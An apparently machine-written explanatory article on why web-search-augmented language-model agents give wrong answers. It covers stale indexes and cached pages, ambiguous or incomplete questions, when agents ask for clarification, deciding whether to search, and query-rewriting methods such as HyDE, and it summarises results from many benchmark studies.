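# Reliability limits of web-search-augmented language-model agents: stale indexes, source bias and ambiguous queries

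## How a search agent answers a question, and where it can fail

A search agent is a language model that decides when to search the web, writes the queries, reads the results and composes an answer, usually with citations. ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek work this way when they search. Developers add search because a language model learns from a fixed body of text, which contains little or nothing from after a date called the training cutoff. A model on its own therefore copes badly with time-sensitive questions, emerging topics and niche subjects (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Search Arena*). When *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on government information, search raised accuracy by an average of 10.0 percentage points. But search can also introduce errors, because the answer now depends on the query, the search service and the pages it returns.

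When a query arrives, a search engine searches its index, a store of web pages copied earlier, rather than the live web. A crawler is a program that builds the index by visiting pages, following their links and saving copies; each visit is a crawl. An agent uses the engine through a search API, a service that takes queries from programs and returns ranked results as data. A result typically consists of a title, a web address and a snippet, the short extract that a reader sees before opening the page.

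### Origins

The technique got its present name from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which joined a text-generating model to an index of 21 million short Wikipedia passages. The system retrieved a few passages for each question and wrote its answer from them, but it could not follow a link or try a second query. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands to query Microsoft's Bing search API, click a link, find a phrase, scroll, quote a passage, or stop and answer. The model learned from about 6,000 human demonstrations, and human judges preferred its best version's answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. Microsoft announced the integration of ChatGPT into Bing on 7 February 2023, according to Fortune (2024). ChatGPT itself gained built-in search on 31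 October 2024, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024). The feature was at first mainly for paying users, but everyone had it by 5 February 2025. The model chose when to search, and outside search providers supplied results.

### The answering loop

*Agentic-R (2026)* describes the basic cycle. The agent reasons about what information it still lacks, writes a query, adds the returned passages to the text it is working from, and repeats until it judges it has enough to answer.

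In an invented example, someone asks a search agent on 10 November 2026, "How much is a monthly pass on the Easton ferry?" The operator raised the price from $80 to $92 on 1 November, after announcing the rise on 1 September.

The agent first has to work out what the question means. More than one town is called Easton, the operator may sell both adult and student passes, and "is" refers to the current fare. The agent then decides whether to search. It could answer immediately with the old fare from the model's training data, but fares change, so a well-designed agent looks up the current one.

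The agent then writes a query, perhaps "Easton ferry monthly pass price November 2026". Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied this step in 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all the agents' queries had fewer than 10 to 15. One prompt can also lead to several queries. In conversations with search, the average ranged from 1.80 on Claude to 4.55 on Grok.

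The search API returns a short ranked list. Amani and colleagues counted an average of 5.46 results per query on DeepSeek and 14.06 on ChatGPT. In the ferry example, suppose the list contains the operator's fares page, a local newspaper's September report on the coming fare increase, and a travel guide. The snippet for the fares page still shows $80, because the index holds a copy from October.

The agent can now open pages or answer from the snippets alone. Agents often open none. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) found in *Retrieved but Not Read* that GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, opened no page in 53.6% of the runs in which it searched. If the ferry agent opens the live fares page, it finds $92. It compares this with the newspaper report, which gives $92 from 1 November, and the travel guide, which gives $80. The dates explain the conflict, so the agent answers $92 and cites the operator.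 If the conflict had remained, it could have searched again with the operator's name.

### Four dates

The ferry agent had to distinguish between four dates, and a mistake about any of them can produce a stale answer, one that was once correct but no longer is when the question is asked.

The training cutoff limits what the model can answer without searching. If the cutoff is in February 2026, the training data includes only the $80 fare. Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest cutoff reported for the models in their study. Without search, Luna correctly answered 24 of 103 open questions about such facts. Even after retrieving the new value, a model may still give the old one.

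The crawl date is the day the search engine last copied the page. If the crawler visited the ferry's fares page on 20 October, the index will list the fare as $80 until the next visit, no matter how soon the operator updated its site. Lewis and colleagues isolated this effect by giving one model two indexes, built from Wikipedia in December 2016 and December 2018, and asking about 82 political offices that had changed hands in between. The model correctly named 68% of the 2018 office-holders with the 2018 index, but only 4% with the 2016 index.

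An agent that opens a page may still get an old copy, because the service that opens it may keep copies of its own. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, put unguessable codes on web pages they controlled, had search services read the pages, changed the codes and asked again. OpenAI's answers lagged behind a change by at least about 30 minutes, and those of Anthropic and xAI by a day or more. Users could not tell from the answer how old the copy was. Of the four companies' APIs in the study, only Anthropic's returned the time it had fetched the page.

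A page's publication date shows when someone published or last edited the text, which may not be when anyone last checked its figures. The travel guide could be dated 5 November 2026 and still list the $80 fare, while the newspaper report, two months older, has the right one. An agent that always trusted the newest page would then choose the wrong fare. Recency often does help, though. In one case from Miroyan and colleagues, a user comparing two answers to a sports question chose the one that cited a news outlet's sports pages, which were more up to date, over the one that cited Wikipedia.

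The user needs to know the period for which a fact holds, which here is up to 31 October for the $80 fare and from 1 November for the $92 fare. Crawl and publication dates are evidence about that period but cannot replace it. An agent that overlooked the starting date in an accurate, recent newspaper report could have answered $92 to someone who asked about the fare in October.

Enrique Lores replaced Alex Chriss as chief executive of PayPal on 1 March 2026. Walters and colleagues gave their agent the date 8 August 2026 and asked whether Chriss was the company's chief executive. The agent sent one query, received 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed the claim, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own website. The source was as authoritative as possible, but the claim had stopped being true five months earlier. The query probably made this error more likely, because it was limited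 to PayPal's site and included Chriss's name, which favours pages about the former chief executive.

### Failure points

The PayPal answer went wrong in more than one place. The table below lists those places in the order an agent reaches them.

| Failure point | What goes wrong | In the ferry example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | The agent answers a question that the user did not mean | It gives the fare for a different Easton |
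| Query | The agent sends a poor query, or none at all | It searches for "Easton ferry $80 pass" |
| Search service | The API returns irrelevant, old or altered results | The operator's fares page is missing from the results |
| Page date | The agent takes an outdated page for a current one | It accepts the copy of 20 October |
| Source | The pages are few, unreliable or copied from one another | Three travel guides repeat the same old price list |
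| Use of evidence | The agent has the right page and still answers wrongly | It retrieves $92 and answers $80 |

How often an agent fails at each point depends on the questions and on how long it keeps searching. Liu and colleagues traced the errors ten models made on 4,097 questions about public services in Canada, the United States and Australia. On average, the model never searched in 34.5% of the errors, and searched but did not retrieve the page with the answer in 37.6%. In the rest, it either retrieved the right page and misused it, or failed again when the researchers gave it the page.

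In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse in 1,243 failed runs on questions that call for long searches. Only 22.8% failed because the agent never looked where the decisive evidence was. In a quarter of the failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in text the agent had retrieved. The agent often settled too early on one candidate answer or dropped a good one.

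Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the amount of searching. Liu and colleagues allowed three rounds of queries and ten pages, whereas the agents that Liang and colleagues studied made a median of 5 to 75 searches and page visits per failed run, depending on the agent. The agents that searched more had a smaller share of failures from missing evidence (a correlation of −0.88 across eight agents). Their remaining errors were in how they used what they had found. The samples also differ, because Liang and colleagues kept only runs in which a human annotator could identify the decisive error from the log.

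### How errors compound

A correct answer usually requires several steps to go right. Suppose that an agent has to interpret the question, write a query, retrieve a good page and read it correctly, and that each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all four succeed is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

The agent fails on almost one question in five, although no single step fails more than once in twenty. For the whole chain to succeed 95% of the time, each step would need a success rate of about 98.7%.

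In practice, failures at the four steps are not independent. A question about a little-known town is more likely than most to lead to a poorly worded query, few results and an unreliable page all at once. If the four steps failed on exactly the same 5% of questions, the agent would be right 95% of the time. If no two steps failed on the same question, the failures would add up to 20% and the agent would be right 80% of the time. The 81% calculated for independent steps is therefore near the bottom of the possible range.

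The calculation also assumes that one failure ruins the answer, but an agent that receives poor results can search again. *When Failures Propagate (2026)* allows for this by planting an error, such as an empty set of results or a query that has drifted from the question, and diagnosing the run only after the agent has had a chance to repair the error or carry it forward. A model may also answer correctly when its search results don't contain the answer. On one standard set of questions, the system that Lewis and colleagues built was right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved documents contained the correct answer.

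Other dependencies make the product too optimistic, especially when the rates come from testing each step in isolation. Walters and colleagues asked the open-weight model gemma-4-31b to judge 50 outdated claims about sport. When they pasted the relevant Wikipedia page into the prompt, which tested only its reading, the model endorsed none of the claims. When it had to pick the same page out of a list of search results, it endorsed 14, all without opening a page.

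An early error also changes what every later step has to work with. Amani and colleagues found that agents take more of their query words from earlier results as a search goes on, so a misleading first page can steer later queries. In the failed runs that Liang and colleagues examined, agents made an average of 16.7 further searches and page visits after the decisive error and generated 47.1% of their total text after that point.

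Liang and colleagues then tried to correct failed runs of Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model. Restarting from the original question corrected 9.4% of them. Resuming at the suspected error with a general hint to reconsider corrected only 5.6%, which the researchers attributed to the flawed earlier steps that remain in a resumed run. Resuming with specific instructions on what to repair corrected 17.4%.

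*Explore Before Committing (2026)* assigns each failed run to the earliest stage at which the error became unrecoverable, because counting every mistake separately would exaggerate the weakness of the later steps. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions with many detailed constraints, about 78% of the failed runs went wrong during exploration, often before the agent had found a reliable direction for its search.

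## Working out what the question means

An answer can go wrong before any search begins if the agent misunderstands the question. Researchers call a question underspecified when it leaves out information needed to know which answer the user wants. The Easton ferry question, for example, did not specify which town or which type of pass the user meant.

### Types of ambiguity

The table below gives an example of each of five common types of ambiguous query. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, took the first two from real Google searches. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, took the other three from research benchmarks and removed a detail from each.

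| Type | Example | What the question leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One name for several entities | How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career? | Which American football player: Clay Matthews Jr. had 69.5 and Clay Matthews III had 91.5 |
| Implicit time | When does the new Family Guy season come out? | Which season is "new", which depends on the date of the question |
| Missing scope | Which countries widely adopted home delivery of HIV drugs? | The period: the full question was about the COVID-19 pandemic |
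| Vague term | How does temperature affect the trapping nets of a fungus? | The species: the full question named *Duddingtonia flagrans* |
| Unstated preference | Which Obsidian plugins can replicate Notion's databases? | The kind of answer: the full question asked for a detailed comparison |

Before *AmbigQA*, researchers who tested question-answering systems generally assumed that each question had one correct answer. Min and colleagues paid workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 Google queries, and over half the queries in the development and test sets had more than one. In a sample of 100 items, the most common source of ambiguity (39%) was a reference that could mean more than one event, such as a television couple's informal and legal weddings. Shared names accounted for 23% and an unstated time for 13%. Prompts to search agents tend to be longer than Google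 queries, so a smaller share of them may be ambiguous.

Some ambiguity becomes visible only when someone looks up the answer. The first Harry Potter film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November, so "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" has two possible answers. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates such cases from questions like "Who won?", whose wording alone shows that something is missing. An agent can respond to "Who won?" only with a general request for more detail, but after searching for the film's release date, it can ask whether the user means the premiere or the cinema release. An agent that decides whether to ask before it has searched will probably miss ambiguities like the one in the film question.

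### How missing details change the answer

Wen and colleagues studied deep research agents, which are search agents that write long reports with citations. Three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, used one such agent, DR Tulu, for two weeks. When a report did not give them what they needed, they rewrote the query and resubmitted it. This produced 203 pairs of first and final queries.

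In 176 of the pairs, the final query contained information the first lacked. Of these first queries, 45% lacked scope, such as a place, period or population, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer. About a fifth lacked more than one. Because the sample includes only conversations in which the first attempt failed, it shows what people tend to leave out but not how often.

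To measure the effect, the researchers removed the same kinds of information from questions in three benchmarks. Each question had up to four shortened variants: one without scope, one with vague terms in place of technical ones, one without preferences, and one with all of these changes. A language model wrote the variants, and two of the researchers checked them. The agents DR Tulu-8B, Tongyi-DR, and GPT-5.4 (with DR Tulu's tools) then answered the full questions and the variants.

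Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored every answer by how well it met the needs expressed in the full question, even when the agent had seen only a shortened version. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

| Benchmark | Agent | Full question | No preferences | No scope | Vague terms | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu-8B | 79.1 | 69.4 | 61.5 | 56.5 | 29.4 |
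| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 | 61.0 | 49.6 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 21.5 |
| ResearchQA | Tongyi-DR | 84.0 | 76.3 | 68.1 | 62.4 | 33.4 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu-8B | 47.7 | 50.4 | 43.1 | 43.8 | 30.8 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 | 52.4 | 49.5 | 48.9 | 49.6 | 37.7 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi-DR | 43.8 | 41.4 | 35.7 | 39.5 | 20.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu-8B | 45.7 | 44.1 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 25.8 |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 | 39.1 | 38.7 | 35.9 | 32.5 | 21.4 |
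| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi-DR | 43.1 | 42.3 | 39.0 | 35.0 | 25.9 |

Making all three changes cut scores by 26% to 65%. Removing scope alone caused a statistically significant loss in seven of the nine rows, as did using vague terms. Removing preferences did so in only four.

Citation precision, the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them, changed little when questions were incomplete. DR Tulu scored 50.5% on full questions and 50.9% on the most incomplete ones. GPT-5.4 scored 70.9% and 68.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Tongyi-DR does not cite its sources. A user who checked the citations would therefore have had no more reason than usual to distrust a report that had missed the point.

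In one case, the researchers removed the mention of surgery from a question about using inhaled tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. DR Tulu then wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 83 to 42. But a vaguer question does not always lower the score. When the researchers replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent" in another question, DR Tulu still discussed the original materials, and its score rose from 59 to 84.

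On the most incomplete questions, the agents showed no sign of noticing that information was missing in 48% to 93% of runs, depending on the agent and the benchmark. DR Tulu and Tongyi-DR asked the user for clarification in 2% of runs or fewer, and GPT-5.4 in 13% to 18%. In the remaining runs, the agent stated an assumption and carried on. Part of GPT-5.4's loss probably comes from the runs in which it asked for clarification, since these contained no answer to score.

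The agents' search queries also contained fewer words from the user's question and more words that appeared in neither the question nor any page the agent had retrieved. This suggests that the models filled the gaps with whatever was most familiar from their training.

### Ask, assume or answer every reading

An agent that notices an ambiguity can answer every reading, ask the user which one is right, or state an assumption and proceed.

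Min and colleagues proposed the first option. To spare the user another exchange, their system returned a list of answers, each with a reworded question that made its reading explicit. This works well for the Harry Potter film, where one sentence can give both dates, but less well when a question has many readings, because the agent has to search for each one and the user has to read all the answers. Even Min and colleagues told their workers to cover at most the three most recent events when a question depended on the date. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) proposed asking the user instead, and supplied 5,653 ambiguous questions with a clarifying question for each.

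A simple calculation shows when asking is worthwhile. Suppose that a question has two readings, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and that the agent answers correctly 90% of the time once it knows the right one. If it goes with the likelier reading, its chance of giving the right answer is

0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63.

If the agent asks first and the reply settles what the question means, its chance of answering correctly is 0.90. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the user would mind being asked less than a fall of 27 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer.

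More generally, if the most likely reading has probability *p* and the agent's accuracy on a known reading is *a*, asking the user which one they meant raises accuracy by *a*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 95%, the gain in the example shrinks to 4.5 percentage points, which a minor annoyance could outweigh. Users will put up with more questions when a wrong answer would lose them money or harm their health.

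Stating an assumption can be better than asking a question, even when the possible readings are fairly evenly balanced. Suppose the burden on the user is 5 points for answering a question and 10 for correcting a wrong assumption. If the agent always asks, the average burden is 5 points. If it states and acts on the likelier reading, and that reading is wrong 30% of the time, the average is 3. This works only if the user notices the assumption and the agent can answer again quickly, so it suits a question about a ferry fare better than a research report that takes half an hour to produce.

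Wen and colleagues found that, under three of the four kinds of change, runs in which the agent stated its assumptions lost more points than runs in which it noticed nothing. This is only weak evidence against stating assumptions. As the researchers point out, the agents may have noticed only the more serious gaps, which would have been harder to fill anyway. The scores also covered only the first answer, so they did not reflect any benefit from helping a user spot and correct a misunderstanding.

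### How often agents ask, and what they gain

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether search agents ask for clarification when they need it. Its 210 questions, in English and Chinese, cannot be settled by search alone. For each one, the researchers chose a little-known answer and a popular alternative, and described only what the two had in common. One question describes a team sport in which players take turns to strike a very fast projectile while the other side tries to intercept it. The intended answer is Hornussen, a Swiss sport played with a puck, but baseball also seems to fit. The agent could learn the distinguishing details only from a simulated user, a language model that replied "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The agent had ten rounds and could search, ask or answer in each.

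The best of 17 models, GPT-5, answered 13.7% of the questions correctly. When the researchers supplied the missing details at the start, GPT-5 got 67.9% right and OpenAI's o3 got 71.5%. Search did little to close the gap. The eight models tested with search but no way to ask a user scored between 6.7% and 9.5%. GPT-5 did better when it could ask but not search (25.2%) than when it could do both, perhaps because it searched instead of asking. Two commercial products, OpenAI Deep Research and Doubao Deep Search, scored 6.7% and 10.0%.

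An agent has to choose useful clarifying questions as well as recognise when to ask them. On a subset of 50 questions, GPT-5 asked fewer than two clarifying questions on average when it was free to choose, and its accuracy was at most 20%. When Deng and colleagues required it to ask at least eight, accuracy rose to 40%. Other models gained less. Claude Sonnet 4 never exceeded 18%, however many questions it had to ask, and GPT-4o-mini did not improve. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o-mini asked more than twice as many questions as GPT-5, but only 21.5% of them were useful, compared with 38.1% for GPT-5.

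These results overstate how much asking for clarification would help with everyday questions. The popular reading of each test question was always wrong, and the researchers rewrote any question that two or more test models could answer without asking. This made *p* in the calculation above very small, whereas in ordinary use the obvious reading is often right.

Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, tested newer models on 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that require several searches in sequence. They inserted an ambiguity or a factual error into one to three of the steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 40.8% of these questions correctly, and 81.0% when the researchers removed the ambiguity. The agents detected factual errors more easily than shared names or unclear criteria, probably because retrieved pages contradict an error but may support several readings of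 a name.

At the ambiguous steps, agents were right 93.4% of the time when they searched and then asked the user, 56.5% when they guessed after little searching, and 51.9% when they searched repeatedly before guessing. The agents chose their own approach, so they may have searched more at the harder steps, which would explain part of the difference between the two kinds of guess. Asking had a much larger advantage because the simulated user supplied a clue that identified the right reading.

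Telling the agents to watch for ambiguity raised average accuracy across ten models only from 28.6% to 33.7%, although the agents became much better at detecting ambiguities. Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as many questions after the warning, but its accuracy fell from 39.8% to 38.9%.

Agents that do other kinds of work show a similar pattern. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 incomplete tasks by removing information from office, programming and tool-use tasks. They let agents question a simulated user who knew the original instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% of the incomplete tool-use tasks without asking, and on 78% when it could ask. It had succeeded on all the complete versions.

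How often the agents asked depended heavily on the model and the task. On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, but both gained 32 points. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and gained 22 points, while Sonnet asked in 11% and gained nothing. On the office tasks, no model gained more than about 7 points.

The software around the model also affects how often an agent asks for clarification. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 practical computer tasks in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage what it sees. Each task had one complete version and six with ambiguous or missing information, for 20,160 runs in all. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions, 25.0% with an ambiguous goal and 12.5% with no stated goal. When instructions were incomplete, agents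 in three of the harnesses asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of runs on average, compared with 26.6% in the fourth.

Nobody replied to these requests, so the researchers estimated the value of a reply by replacing the result of each run in which the agent asked with that agent's average result on the complete task. By this estimate, asking would raise success by 24.1 points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 points when a constraint was missing, such as a ban on opening certain files. When a constraint was missing, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks and broke the unstated rule every time. A search question that omits its scope creates a similar problem, because the search results may not show that the user wanted only one country or period.

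### Needless questions

Users may dislike being questioned, especially when they expect a search tool to save them time. Pu and colleagues say that asking interrupts the user, delays the work and, if it happens too often, reduces trust, but they did not measure these effects. The simulated users in such experiments do not lose patience, so the available evidence shows how many questions are useless but not how much people mind them.

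That number can be high. In *Clarify-Then-Search*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed details such as dates and places from real queries to the Chinese search engine Baidu, then had seven models ask a simulated user about the 518 incomplete queries that resulted. The user could reveal only what the original query contained, and answered "unknown" to anything else. When the models could ask one question, between 60% and 70% of the replies were "unknown". At that rate, the 27-point gain in the earlier example falls to between 8 and 11 points.

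Questions about location were the least productive. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked about location in half of its questions, and across the models, 75% to 87% of questions about location alone received no useful reply. A real user could often have named a place, so the true share of wasted questions may be lower. But a place the user never thought to mention may not have mattered to the answer.

Even so, asking questions helped on average. Each final answer received a score out of 100 based on how many of the important facts in a reference answer to the original query it included. The average score was 19.4 without any questions. One question raised it to between 22.5 and 26.5, depending on the model, and three questions raised it to between 26.2 and 28.3. GPT-5.2, the best model with one question, did not improve further with the third.

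Pu and colleagues found similarly diminishing returns when they varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about its user. The model asked 124 questions over 300 runs and gained 16.7 points on a measure of partial progress when told that the user was a busy executive. It asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points without any such information, and asked 266 and gained 25.6 when told that the user was waiting to help. The last 80 questions therefore added only 2.3 points, compared with 6.6 for the 62 before them.

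To ask fewer needless questions, an agent has to distinguish an unclear request from a task that is merely difficult. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents give two ratings, one for their confidence in the next action and one for how incomplete the request was. The agents asked for clarification when the second rating reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Half the test tasks were incomplete.

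On simulated household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked few needless questions, since 94% of the runs in which it asked were on incomplete tasks, but it asked on only 48% of the incomplete tasks. Raising the threshold to 0.75 almost eliminated needless questions but reduced that 48% to 4%. On shopping tasks, GPT-5.1 did badly even at the original threshold. Only 27% of the runs in which it asked were on incomplete tasks, and it asked on only 11% of the incomplete tasks. GLM-4.7 did much better on the same shopping tasks, where the corresponding figures were 69% and 83%, so a developer would have to tune the threshold for each model and type of task.

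The extra rating also slightly lowered average success, to 27.0% across five models and five sets of tasks, compared with 28.6% for agents that rated only their confidence in the next action. Matsnev found that in some failed runs the agent had devoted much of its reasoning to whether the request was complete and little to the task itself.

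## Deciding whether to search and writing the queries

After interpreting a question, an agent has to decide whether to search. Answering from the model's training data may give a stale answer, but searching needlessly wastes time and may retrieve a distractor, a document that supports a wrong answer.

### The decision to search

In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 decide whether to search, using 288 questions about facts such as a company's current chief executive. Every answer had changed since the models' training cutoffs, so neither model could be right without searching. The questions contained words such as "currently", and Kale checked that a simple Google search gave the new answer in the first one or two results. The models could search at most twice.

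GPT-5-mini searched on 87.5% of the questions and answered 68.4% correctly, while Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 91.0% and answered 60.8% correctly. Failing to search was a real problem, but both models made most of their errors after searching. Of GPT-5-mini's 91 wrong answers, 36 came without a search and 55 after one. Of Haiku's 113, 26 came without a search and 87 after one.

Kale blames weak queries, partly because accuracy was lower on questions where the models searched twice. The evidence is indirect, because those questions may have been harder and Kale did not assess the retrieved pages. Some errors could have come from the companies' search services, which may not return the same results as Google, or from models that misread good results.

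Search also helped with older facts. On 783 questions about facts from before the cutoffs, GPT-5-mini answered 52.3% correctly without search and 84.6% with search available. Haiku improved from 41.4% to 74.7%. Where GPT-5-mini searched, it corrected 295 wrong answers and turned 33 right answers wrong. Each correction cost about three cents in search fees. But the models also became overconfident. The average gap between GPT-5-mini's stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 10 to 27 percentage points.

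Assistants differ widely in how readily they search. Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations to four models through their APIs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on 825 prompts, Grok-4.3 on 766, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584 and GPT-5.3-chat on 140. Part of the difference comes from the instructions companies give their models about when to search. OpenAI's o4-mini searched on 634 prompts with its own instructions and 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's. Giving o4-mini's instructions to GPT-5.3-chat raised its count only from 140 to 169, so the model itself seems to matter more.

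More searching did not reliably produce better answers. The researchers took the prompts on which each model had chosen to search, collected a second set of answers with search switched off, and had another model score both sets for factual accuracy on a five-point scale. With search, GPT-5.3-chat's average rose from 2.81 to 3.50, but Claude's fell from 3.41 to 3.29. Answers to prompts on which the models chose not to search scored higher, between 3.85 and 4.42. The researchers take this as a sign that models are good at judging when they don't need to search. Those prompts may also have been easier, and the experiment did not test whether search would have improved the answers.

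Small models are especially prone to searching too little. *Search, Do not Guess* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that combine facts from more than one Wikipedia page. Qwen3-32B, with 32 billion parameters, searched about three times per question, while the 1.7-billion-parameter version searched 1.72 times, even though it stores less knowledge. After training on examples of always looking facts up, the small model searched 2.47 times per question, and its score for overlap with the correct answers rose from 42.3 to 57.6, close to the large model's 60.3.

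In another test, each model skipped the searches whose answers it was most confident it could supply itself. Skipping the top 10% lowered the large model's score by 0.6 points and the small model's by 15.0. Skipping 20% lowered the large model's score by 5.2 points. Confidence is probably a worse guide when facts change, because a model can be confident in a fare that was correct until last month.

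### One question, several kinds of query

An agent that decides to search has to turn the user's words into one or more queries, a step called query rewriting. Suppose that on 10 November 2026 a user writes, "I start a job in Easton next week. Is the monthly ferry pass still cheaper than driving over the bridge every day?" The bridge toll is $2 each way, or $84 for a month with 21 working days. The ferry pass was cheaper than the toll when it cost $80, but it now costs $92.

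The table shows what the agent might send to a search service under each of the main methods.

| Method | What the agent sends |
|---|---|
| No rewriting | The user's whole message |
| Rewriting for the engine | Easton ferry monthly pass price vs bridge toll |
| Invented answer | "A monthly pass on the Easton ferry costs $80, while drivers who cross the bridge daily pay about $84 in tolls..." |
| Parallel queries | Easton ferry monthly pass price; Easton ferry fares November 2026; Easton ferry commuter ticket cost |
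| Decomposition | Easton ferry monthly pass price; Easton bridge toll for cars |
| Trained query writing | Easton ferry monthly pass; then, after a result mentions a fare rise, Easton ferry fares from 1 November 2026; then Easton bridge toll for cars |

An agent can combine these methods. It might split the question in two and then send several versions of each part.

### Rewriting for the engine

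The first two methods in the table date from 2022 and 2023. Both are separate components placed in front of a search engine, a design that is now mostly historical because current agents write queries as part of their own reasoning. The early experiments are still useful because they isolate the effect of the query.

*Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Ma, Gong and colleagues, 2023) presented a method called Rewrite-Retrieve-Read. A language model received the question, a few worked examples and an instruction to write the search queries it needed, if any. Microsoft's Bing ran the queries. ChatGPT then read the original question and the retrieved text and answered.

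The researchers also trained a much smaller model, with 770 million parameters, to rewrite queries. They first trained it on ChatGPT's rewrites that had led to correct answers. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended on ChatGPT's final answer and on whether the retrieved text contained the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected wording.

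| Query | HotpotQA | AmbigNQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 32.4 | 42.1 | 41.9 |
| Original question | 30.5 | 45.8 | 43.2 |
| ChatGPT's rewrite | 32.8 | 46.4 | 46.0 |
| Small trained model's rewrite | 34.4 | 47.8 | 45.7 |

Rewriting improved on the original question every time, though by less than four points. On HotpotQA, searching with the original question was worse than not searching, probably because a long question with several parts matches few pages well. One such question asked for a 2017 film starring two named actors and "the youngest daughter of Lady Mary-Gaye Curzon". Bing found the answer only after ChatGPT had separated the part about the daughter from the part about the film.

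More recent results show that the benefit depends on the search method. Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, trained a model to paraphrase questions for better retrieval and measured the results with nDCG@10, a score out of 100 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. On a set of Google questions, paraphrasing raised the score by about 3.8 points for BM25, a traditional method that matches keywords, and by 0.6 to 2.2 points for Contriever, which compares meanings. On another set of web queries, it lowered Contriever's score by 3.4 to 7.1 points.

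### Searching with an invented answer

A question may share few words with the page that contains its answer. Search engines can reduce this problem with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. But a short question may still have a rather different embedding from a page of facts.

HyDE (Hypothetical Document Embeddings) therefore searches with a made-up answer. In *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022) had a language model write a passage answering the question, whether or not the answer was correct. An encoder model then converted the passage into an embedding, and the system retrieved the real documents with the closest embeddings. In the ferry example, the invented passage might give the wrong fare but still resemble the operator's fares page closely enough for the system to find it.

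The model can write several passages and average them. With *N* invented passages *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, the question *q* and the encoder *f*, the embedding used for the search is

*v* = [*f*(*d*₁) + … + *f*(*d*ₙ) + *f*(*q*)] / (*N* + 1).

Gao and colleagues point out that this assumes the query is unambiguous. If half the passages described one town called Easton and half described another, their average might lie between the two and match neither town's pages well.

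On a 2019 set of web searches, HyDE raised the nDCG@10 score from 44.5 to 61.3 with an encoder that was not trained on examples of relevant search results. With an encoder that was trained on such examples, HyDE raised the score only from 62.1 to 67.4, and on the 2020 set only from 63.2 to 63.5. When a weaker model wrote the passages for the trained encoder, the scores were 60.2 and 62.1, lower than without HyDE.

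The gain from HyDE can disappear with strong modern encoders. In a test on web queries in *Bridging the Question-Answer Gap in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), HyDE retrieved 76.8% of the relevant passages in the first five results, while the original query retrieved 80.6%. In *AstroGenesis* (2026), a search system for astrophysics papers, HyDE raised the share of relevant papers among the candidates from 92.0% to 94.3% for questions that needed several papers. For questions that needed only one, it found no more of the right papers and ranked them lower. The developers plan to use HyDE's invented passage to collect candidates and the original query to rank them.

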